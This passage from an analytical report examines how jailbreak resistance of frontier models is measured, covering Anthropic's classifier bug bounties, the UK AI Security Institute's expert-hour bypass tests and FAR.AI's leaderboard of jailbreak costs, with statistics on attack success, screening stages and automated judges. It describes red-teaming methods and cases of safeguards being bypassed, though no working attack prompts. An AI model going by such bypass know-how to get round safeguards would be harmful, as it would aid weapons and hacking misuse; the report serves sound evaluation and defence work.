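|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without probe | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
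| 2026 production version, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks against the older design. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks depends partly on the threshold for calling a jailbreak universal. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions in a field. By that definition, the jailbreak that got answers to at least six of the eight questions would be universal, and the production version's total would be one.

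The reductions in computing and refusals are clearer. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic. It also reports 87% fewer refusals than the research version of early 2025, a drop from 0.38% of requests to 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Compared with the older design's 0.073% on real traffic, the drop is about a third, and the two-stage system without a probe refused fewer requests than the new system. Scientists probably get more than their share of the false positives, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

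### What hours without a universal jailbreak prove

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−rT). With 1,736 hours, this chance is at least 5% for any rate up to about one per 580 hours. The result is therefore compatible with a system that one person working full time would break in three or four months, on average.

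The evidence that the 2026 version is more robust than the older design is also weaker than the table might suggest. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with a one-in-three chance of producing none. For high-risk jailbreaks, the same calculation gives a 12% chance of finding one or none. These calculations unrealistically assume that every query is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, so the classifiers were not the only difference between rounds.

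The two-stage system without a probe is the clearest example of a bounty missing jailbreaks. Bounty testers sent it 569,000 queries and found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and developed mitigations specific to the attack. The institute notes that the attack took months of research, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers.

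Anthropic's main concern is people with a basic scientific or technical education, most of whom could not do what these experts did. The bounties are better evidence about this group. But a novice doesn't have to discover a jailbreak if an expert publishes or sells one. Anthropic thinks an expert is unlikely to sell one privately to a novice, partly because other testers would probably find the same weakness and report it.

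Whether they would report it depends on the reward. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its maximum payment, then $26,000, came to $520 an hour for someone who needed 50 hours. But testers cannot know in advance whether they will succeed. Averaged over all the hours testers spent, the first programme paid about $20 an hour and the demonstration about $15. Professionals with better-paid work might reasonably stay away. Anthropic says the bounty would lose some of its value if universal jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere, and it pays outside firms to watch black markets for signs of this.

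Outsiders cannot easily check the count either. The terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before revealing a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic alone decides which reports qualify.

The tests were easier for attackers than the real product would be in one important way, because testers could keep triggering the classifiers without losing access. The 2026 paper's query totals include only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. For the older design, that means more than 8,600 refusals, spread across all the testers, for every universal jailbreak found. A developer that watches for repeated refusals would have had many chances to intervene. The UK institute also used accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would probably have gotten an ordinary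 account banned.

All these results concern a small set of questions about weapons. The demonstration covered only chemical weapons, and the current bounty covers only biological threats. Even within these fields, results depend on the question. In the first programme, four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest. The results provide no evidence about fraud or hacking, although Anthropic later added cybersecurity classifiers to Claude Fable 5. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against plans that need only a little help from the model.

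Red-teaming results also apply only where the classifiers are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in one of its reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to these platforms and did not need a jailbreak to avoid the classifiers.

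## The UK AI Security Institute's tests: how many expert hours a bypass takes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has its own specialists attack a system and records how long they need to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's bounties instead count how many jailbreaks a crowd of paid testers finds. AISI's specialists found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing up to late 2025.

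When every system fails, a pass-or-fail test can't distinguish strong safeguards from weak ones, but the time taken to break them can. One leading system in the report took an expert 10 minutes to break. Another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Real attackers also need time, so these measurements can feed into an estimate of risk, but only once we know who the testers were and what help they had.

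### Who the testers are and what they get

The testers' regular job is to find new attacks. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) describes his AISI team's two years of testing with most of the leading developers. The team uses manual and automated attacks, and for Claude Fable 5 it also brought in cybersecurity experts.

Developers often give the team far more access than a customer has. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent for biological misuse, run between May and August 2025. OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes even closer access. Testers could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of the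 policy and learn immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker has to guess which safeguard caused a refusal.

AISI measures the time an expert takes to develop a universal jailbreak, but it describes two standards for success. In the comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours, the model had to comply with a high share of the harmful requests that its developer had trained it to refuse. AISI cautions that meeting this standard doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. AISI used a stricter standard for its comparisons between developers and types of harm, requiring answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

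The 10 minutes include finding a publicly known attack, and the seven hours include developing a new one. In its report, AISI doesn't explain how to count time spent on tools built before the test, or how to add up the hours of several people working at once.

AISI calls a jailbreak universal if it works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. Unlike Anthropic in its bounties, AISI doesn't publish a minimum share of requests the jailbreak must work on. Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that consistently produces harmful, accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project would need, so one toxic answer doesn't count. The requests may all come from one field. AISI times jailbreaks for biological misuse separately from those for other harms, and a jailbreak that is universal in one field may fail in another.

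### The rise from ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the 42-fold increase from 10 minutes to seven hours as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. The report itself doesn't name the two systems or say that they came from the same developer, so some of the difference may be between companies rather than between generations.

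The expert also did different work in the two tests, using an already published attack on the first system. If that attack had not been public, the bypass might have taken much longer. Once someone publishes a jailbreak for the second system, bypassing it could also take ten minutes, unless the developer fixes the weakness first. The figures therefore depend partly on what attackers already knew at the time.

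Each figure also comes from a single test. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, so that the time to a jailbreak follows an exponential distribution, one result of seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about two to 136 hours (90% interval). The same calculation gives a range of about two to 800 for the ratio between the two systems. Luck alone would therefore not easily explain the whole difference, but "40-fold" is much less precise than it appears. AISI also chose this pair to illustrate progress, and the calculation does not account for that choice.

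AISI links the progress to extra layers of protection, including new safety training and real-time monitoring, and to greater efforts by developers to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

### Large gaps between fields and developers

Davies also said in his talk that, for one model, his team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. The report's text says only that the biological jailbreak took much more expert time.

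Developers have focused their safeguards on biology, and a monitor built for one field may do nothing in another. Fields with few legitimate uses are also easier to protect, because blocking more requests inconveniences fewer people. Consistent with this, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in a biology test and 80.6% in a cybersecurity test. However, the tests used different cases, so the cybersecurity cases may have been harder.

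This gap helps explain why public evidence about jailbreaks seems contradictory. Davies points out that a developer can report strong results for a new model while people on social media quickly show it producing toxic text. Both can be right if they tested different kinds of request. Safeguards can also miss some requests within a protected field, and AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

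Bypass times also vary widely between developers. Davies says that some of the latest models took his team about 30 minutes to bypass and others about five hours. According to AISI, some recent systems could be bypassed with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. Open-weight models took about as little time as the less well-defended hosted ones.

### Capability and robustness

AISI tested whether more capable models resist attacks better, since they might be better at recognising attempts to misuse them. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public contest it ran with the security company Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.31 in a simple linear model). Davies describes the trend as positive but small compared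 with the 40-fold difference in expert time.

AISI based the R² on the average success rate of attacks selected from the contest, not on expert hours. The contest covered several kinds of harm, and Davies calls GPQA a flawed measure of capability. The result therefore can't show how long AISI's experts would need to bypass a more capable model's safeguards against biological misuse. It does suggest that developers shouldn't expect models to resist attacks better just because they are more capable.

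OpenAI reports that in static tests on one set of biological jailbreaks, GPT-5.5 Thinking refused 11.5%, its successor GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8%, and GPT-6 Astra 97.3%. OpenAI credits its robustness training for Astra's result. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, since OpenAI built the test from prompts meant to defeat earlier models. But the fall from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 shows that a newer model can do worse. AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into safeguards.

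### The 2026 tests of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5

The times for these three models concern cybersecurity, so they don't continue the earlier series, which concerned biological misuse and rose from 10 minutes to seven hours.

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert red teaming. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final version because the system it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from other external testing campaigns, but this doesn't show that it blocked the one AISI found.

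GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, went through several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some allowed the model to complete long tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The jailbreaks also didn't appear to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks. This matters because a jailbreak that impairs the model's abilities may get it to comply without giving useful help.

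OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported by launch. It doesn't report that AISI retested those last fixes, and AISI expected further red teaming to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one GPU, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Its mitigations cut the success rate of the best attack from those searches from 10% to zero. AISI's results show why blocking that attack doesn't establish that the safeguards would stop a new one.

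The first test of Claude Fable 5 was short, but it covered the final launch version of the cyber safeguards. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking. In about two more days, AISI extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model used tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. AISI couldn't reliably get the model to complete long tasks, but was still modifying the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

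Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether they did so here depends on what counts as a failure, because testers bypassed them within hours on single questions but still couldn't reliably complete long attacks after more than two days. Anthropic had weighted the classifiers' training data towards long tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse. AISI warned against comparing the times with its other results, since it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. In its account of the test, Anthropic promises further work with AISI but doesn't describe a specific fix or retest.

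OpenAI did not report expert hours in its section on jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which require the model to behave in a prohibited way and still perform the task well. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added mitigations and says it is still testing them.

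AISI's GPT-5.6 results remain relevant to two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, because OpenAI gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. However, the models themselves are better at refusing. In the static cyber test, GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8% of jailbreaks and GPT-6 Luna 87.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Fable 5 result is harder to apply to Fable 5.1, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for that model, but the AISI test described here covered the cyber safeguards.

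### Turning hours into expected harm

A safeguard that takes seven hours to bypass might seriously hinder a curious teenager but only slightly inconvenience a criminal group. The figure is of little use until the developer has specified the attacker, as AISI recommends in its five-principle plan, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces an example by Clymer and colleagues, in which the developer uses the hours testers spent to estimate how long an attacker's whole project would take. The developer then estimates what share of attackers would persist that long, and how much harm the AI system would add.

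The first of these estimates is difficult if the testers are experts and the attacker is a novice. AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack but gives no figure. The developer must also estimate how often the attacker will need a new jailbreak. One universal jailbreak may last for the whole project if nobody notices it, but the attacker needs a new one each time the developer finds and blocks the current one.

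An invented example shows how much these choices matter. A harmful project takes 300 days without AI and 60 with an unprotected model. In one version, an expert finds a jailbreak in seven hours, or about a day, and uses it throughout the project. In the other, a novice needs 20 times as long to find a jailbreak, and the developer blocks each one after ten days of use. The novice therefore needs six jailbreaks at 140 hours each, which adds 105 eight-hour days. Attackers in the example give up at a constant daily rate, so the share who last T days is e^(−T/m), where m is their average patience in days.

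| Situation | Length of project | Share who finish, average patience 60 days | Share who finish, average patience 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 300 days | 0.7% | 19% |
| Unprotected model | 60 days | 37% | 72% |
| Safeguards, expert with one lasting jailbreak | 61 days | 36% | 71% |
| Safeguards, novice with six jailbreaks | 165 days | 6% | 40% |

In the expert's case, the safeguards prevent less than 2% of the harm the model would otherwise add. In the novice's case, they prevent 84% if attackers are impatient and 60% if attackers are patient. All of these results are based on the same seven-hour test.

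If there were ten attempts a year and each success caused £100 million of damage, the protected model would add about £57 million of expected harm a year from impatient novices and £211 million from patient ones. Both figures are proportional to the damage assumed per success.

The developer can measure how long its own testers take, how often its monitoring flags them and how quickly it fixes the jailbreaks it finds. It has to guess most of the other inputs. Attackers' patience, the number of attempts and the damage from a successful attack are the most uncertain, because these attacks are rare or have never happened. The 20-fold difference between expert and novice in this example is also a guess. Experiments on uplift can narrow the estimate of how long the project would take without AI, but they rarely follow a whole project.

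Attackers whom the developer catches are harder to account for. The safety case treats a ban as a delay, which is reasonable for someone who opens another account and carries on, but less accurate for an arrest, which may end the project altogether. Detection rates from red teaming may also be misleading, because testers face no real punishment and so have little reason to be careful. A cautious criminal might trigger fewer alarms, but would probably also work more slowly.

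AISI also makes a broader argument for safeguards that doesn't depend on modelling individual attackers. As the cost of building a model with a given capability falls, more developers can build one, and some will protect it poorly. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay when dangerous capabilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and defenders time to prepare. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". It estimates that open models were only four to eight months behind closed ones in 2025, which limits the buffer that safeguards on hosted models can provide.

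### Objections to the measure

Individual skill varies so much that a small team's time may be a poor guide to how long other attackers would take. In Anthropic's public demonstration, for example, most of the people who passed one question never passed all eight. Another competent team might take several times as long as AISI's, or find a weakness AISI missed. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. If several teams attacked the same system independently, the spread of their times would show how much the result depends on the tester.

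Privileged access makes the tests easier than a real attack on the same product. AISI's times may be much shorter than an equally skilled outsider would need, and its GPT-5.6 results in particular don't show how long a criminal would take. Testing the same safeguards with a second team on ordinary accounts would show how large the difference is. Privileged access still helps testers find weaknesses, and it partly compensates for deadlines that criminals don't have.

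The testers also learn between tests, which makes comparisons over time difficult. Davies says his team has responded to each advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks. If the experts in the seven-hour test were better than those in the 10-minute test, comparing the times understates how much the safeguards improved. A later test can also take less time because it reuses earlier work. AISI spent months developing its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers, but reusing it elsewhere might take only hours.

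The most serious limitation for outsiders is that AISI depends on developers for its special access. Developers decide which version the testers receive and when, and a late or faulty version can leave an important question unanswered, as happened with GPT-5.5. Public reporting also depends partly on developers, because AISI's trends report doesn't name the systems it compares and the results for named models come from the developers' own documents. Customers therefore can't use the trends report to choose the better-protected system. Anthropic reproduced AISI's statement on Fable 5, including the warning against comparing times, while OpenAI summarised the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 tests in its own words.

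Even so, both companies published findings unfavourable to them, and their cooperation gave AISI a chance to report weaknesses before criminals used them. Requiring companies to let AISI retest the final version, and to publish the result, would remove much of the remaining doubt about whether a reported fix worked.

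## FAR.AI's leaderboard: what a reusable jailbreak costs to find

AISI measures the effort of a bypass in expert hours. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks against named models from four developers and estimated, in dollars, the usage fees an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000. Their ranking of the models is better supported than the dollar figures.

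### The requests and the attacks

The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half ask for specific technical information without mentioning a harmful purpose. Two outside specialists rated each of these requests on whether it made scientific sense and whether it had any ordinary legitimate use. The specialists agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have industrial uses. The other half state their harmful purpose more openly, and no outside specialists reviewed them.

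The models almost never complied with the plain requests. FAR.AI sent each request ten times to each model, for a total of 360 attempts per model. Claude Fable 5 complied with none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini with one each, and Grok with 15. Nearly all the successes in the main test were therefore due to the attacks.

Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 components, most of which they adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from components that tend to work, without tailoring them to any model. The test is static because the team fixed all 1,500 attacks in advance.

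### Three stages of screening

Trying every attack with every request on four models would take more than two million exchanges. FAR.AI saved money by dropping weak attacks early:

1. Each attack tries eight requests per field and advances if it works on at least four.
2. The remaining attacks try 24 new requests per field and advance if they work on at least half.
3. The attacks still left try all 72 requests in the field. An attack that works on at least 75% of them, or 54 requests, counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

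The first stage rejects few good attacks. An attack that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it, but only a slightly better than even chance of reaching 54 successes in the last stage.

An attack can be universal for explosives but fail for hacking. FAR.AI counts an attack once in a model's totals if it was universal in at least one field, even if it worked in several.

### Results by model

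| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,000 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,000 | 0 |

The expert made half as many attacks, so the totals understate the effect of expertise. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with this red-teamer's experience could expect to find a working jailbreak for either model within two or three tries. But all 500 attacks reflect one person's judgement, and another expert might do better or worse.

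The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. The ten combinations of field and model for Grok and Gemini ranked almost identically under the two kinds of attack (a rank correlation of 0.93). A developer may therefore be able to find where its safeguards are weakest with a cheap random search, even if the search greatly understates how weak they are.

FAR.AI also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse.

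### From a count to a price

The $58 average is what FAR.AI spent on random attacks against Grok divided by the 63 universal jailbreaks it found. Its total spending was therefore about $3,700 for Grok and, by the same calculation, about $5,000 for Gemini.

A real attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to make sure that it works reliably. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues model an attacker who takes candidate attacks in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, the number needed to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 85% with reasonable confidence. The expected cost is

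C = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / Σwᵢ) × D

Here c is the average price of one request, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the first eight, and V is the number of candidates. For each candidate i, wᵢ is the chance that it passes both tests, so V / Σwᵢ is the number of candidates the attacker can expect to work through. D is a correction for near-duplicates:

D = Σᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼ / Σᵢ wᵢ²

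The overlap ρᵢⱼ is the number of components that attacks i and j share, divided by the number that appear in either, excluding components common to all attacks. For ten equally effective attacks, D is 1 if no pair overlaps and 5.5 if every pair has an overlap of one half, which makes the estimated cost 5.5 times as high.

Timm and colleagues do not publish every input, but their results for Grok in hacking are enough for most of the calculation. An attacker who skips the first test and sends 103 requests with every candidate would pay $954. Dividing by 103 gives $9.26 for the other factors combined. An attacker who uses the first test pays $206, almost 80% less, and 206 / 9.26 is about 22 requests per candidate. If s is the share of candidates that go on to the longer test, then 8 + 95s = 22, so s is about 15%, or one in seven. This assumes that nearly all good attacks pass the first test.

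The correction for near-duplicates is harder to justify. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, an attacker who picks at random will need about 90 tries on average to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. Near-duplicates matter more to the developer, who may be able to block all ten with one fix. D is therefore a better measure of how many separate weaknesses a model has than of what an attacker would pay to find a jailbreak.

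The estimated cost varies considerably with the method. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), lists $24 for Grok in hacking, which is a simple average, while the formula gives $206. Depending on the size of the first test, the median cost across the five fields ranged from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini and from $122 to $925 for Grok. Grok was the cheapest to break at every setting, followed by Gemini.

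The launch post also describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every field. The results don't support so broad a claim if it means a universal jailbreak, because FAR.AI found none for Grok 4.5 in biology. The breakdown by field suggests one reason:

| Field | Grok 4.5: plain requests blocked before the model answered | Grok 4.5: cost by the formula | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests blocked before the model answered | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost by the formula |
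|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | above $14,200 | 99% | above $14,200 |
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Hacking | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Both models seem to have a filter that mainly covers biology, the only field in which random search found no universal jailbreak for them. This fits AISI's finding that developers have concentrated their safeguards there. But a filter that catches some plain requests doesn't guarantee strong protection against jailbreaks. Grok blocked 39% of plain requests in chemistry, yet that was the field where its jailbreak cost the least to find. Such a filter isn't always necessary either, since GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack despite blocking few plain requests at this stage in chemistry and explosives. Claude Fable 5 blocked all plain requests in all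 five fields.

### What zero successes can show

If a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks, the chance that 1,000 random picks include none is (1 − p)^1000, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. Finding none therefore rules out rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence. The true rate could still be 0.2% or zero, so the result sets a lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak but no upper limit.

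Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the highest plausible success rate after n failures is roughly 3/n. It is 3% after 100 failures, 0.6% after 500 and 0.03% after 10,000. The lower limit on cost rises in proportion to the number of failures, so it depends on the tester's budget as well as on the safeguards. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random attacks without success, it could have reported a limit ten times as high for the same model.

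More trials also narrow the estimates for the weaker models. For Grok, 63 successes in 1,000 trials are consistent with a true success rate of about 5% to 8%, or an average cost of $46 to $74. Gemini's 18 successes give a wider range of about $180 to $440. Four times as many trials would roughly halve the width of these ranges.

Timm and colleagues write that they are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak for the stronger models, if one exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. The rule of three supports only a weaker claim, about what attackers would spend on average. If each try has a 0.3% chance of success, an attacker needs 333 tries on average but has a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100.

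The $14,200 limit is also questionable because it is the same for all 12 combinations of model and field without a success, even though the formula uses each model's own price per request. The limit is the same even for an attacker who skips the first test, who should pay up to 13 times as much when almost every candidate fails.

FAR.AI's headline compares this lower limit of $14,200 with Grok's simple average of $58. A fairer comparison would use the same method for both. Testing one random attack on Gemini cost about $5. If it cost the same on the stronger models, 333 attacks would cost about $1,700, which is six times Gemini's average and 29 times Grok's. The real gap could be much larger, since $1,700 would also be a lower limit. But the claim that costs vary "over a hundredfold" depends on the $14,200 figure, which is less certain.

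### How often the automated judges were wrong

Three automated judges, all running on the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4-mini, scored every answer. They rated how fully the answer complied, how relevant it was, and how many of the harmful details on a prepared checklist it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 on the checklist.

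To check the judges, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers by hand. The judges' verdicts matched theirs on 89% of the answers. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Agreement was 86% before the team rechecked the 84 disputed answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. Because the team rechecked only the disputed answers, this review could only improve the judges' results.

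False successes barely affect the totals. An attack needs 54 successes out of 72, and an error rate of 2.3% would add one or two false ones. Even the 7.6% rate in chemistry would add only five or six.

The 75% threshold makes missed successes matter more. If the judges miss 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that works on 75% of requests would score about 58% and not count. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, so the totals would omit most jailbreaks that work on between 75% and 98%.

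The effect is probably smaller than that. FAR.AI picked most of the 600 answers so that the judges had counted about half of them as successes, and the 23.6% depends on this mix. The calculation can also start from the judges' verdicts. On Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, people confirmed 188 of the 194 answers the judges had called successes, but also found that 58 of the 206 the judges had called failures were successes. At these rates, an attack that scores exactly 75% really works on about 80% of requests. The effective threshold is therefore probably between 80% and 98%, and the totals for Grok and Gemini are too low on either calculation.

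In biology, the judges missed a third of real successes. At that rate, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67% on average and fall short of the threshold. Since FAR.AI did find ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, the judges must do better with the strongest attacks, perhaps because these produce fuller answers. Still, the zeros in biology may be partly due to the judges' errors rather than the models' filters.

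For the stronger models, nobody knows what share of successes the judges miss. FAR.AI checked 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after review, found no real successes. By the rule of three, real successes made up less than about 1.5% of answers in those runs, so the judges probably did not overlook many jailbreaks. However, both models are older than the ones in the final comparison.

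### What the test leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. Nasr and colleagues' retest of twelve defences showed how much difference adaptation can make. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attacks here, but AISI's specialists repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. One of the leaderboard's researchers also appears to have co-written AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

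The dollar figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building those tools, the expert's time, and the risk of getting caught. An attacker who needs 333 candidates must send at least 2,600 harmful requests, and the model will refuse nearly all of them, so monitoring has plenty of time to detect the attack. But against Grok, an attacker needs only about 16 random candidates.

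FAR.AI tested only conversations through the developers' APIs, not tasks in which a model uses tools. The judges did not check whether answers were accurate or gave any uplift, so some of the jailbreaks may have little practical use. Timm and colleagues argue that differences in accuracy are unlikely to change the ranking because the models are so far apart.

The results also don't show how many harmless requests Claude Fable 5 blocks. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

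Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google tests its models extensively and protects them with several layers of safeguards. FAR.AI's totals do treat all universal jailbreaks alike, and without a check on accuracy it's hard to say how much harm any of them could cause. But differences in severity don't explain why the same attacks worked on Gemini and failed on Claude and GPT.

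Developers may eventually have a shared way to settle such arguments. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Frontier Model Forum proposal to grade jailbreaks much as security researchers grade software vulnerabilities. The grade would depend on what an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. FAR.AI's test is quite a good measure of how widely a jailbreak works, but it provides little information about what an attacker gains.

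### Newer models

FAR.AI plans to add major models as developers release them, but its published results date from July 2026. More recent tests by others use different measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attack attempt succeeds. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't extend FAR.AI's series, because a model could have a rate of 5.7% without any universal jailbreak if different attacks each worked on a few requests.

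The order of the models may already have changed. The security company F5 ranks models by their resistance to its own attacks. In August, according to *Capability is closing the open-closed gap, security is not* (2026), Claude Fable 5 entered the ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, in line with FAR.AI's results. But a later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third and Claude Fable 5.1 seventh. This is a good reason not to judge newer Grok models by the July figures, though it doesn't prove that Grok 4.7 would withstand FAR.AI's attacks.

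### The Minimal Standard as a floor

FAR.AI published its results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques reliably produces practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

The standard is limited to protection that competitors already provide. FAR.AI recommends defence in depth with publicly described safeguards, including monitors that read the model's reasoning. It also advises developers to test combinations of attack techniques, since a model may resist each one separately but fail against several together. FAR.AI calls the weaknesses it found fixable, but the strongest safeguards in its test took more than a year of repeated testing and repair.

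Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it, because a model that fails has weaknesses that a cheap random search can find and that other developers have shown how to fix. A passing model may still be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker, or to an attack that works on 70% of requests, which is too few to count as universal in FAR.AI's test. Even a much lower success rate might be enough for someone who needs the answer to one particular question.

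FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing. A common minimum standard would also matter because attackers can try another model when one refuses them. However, a purchasing requirement would strongly encourage developers to train against the listed techniques, and FAR.AI gave them an unredacted report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses. As with any static test, a better score next time might then reflect training on similar attacks. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change and says it held some attacks back.

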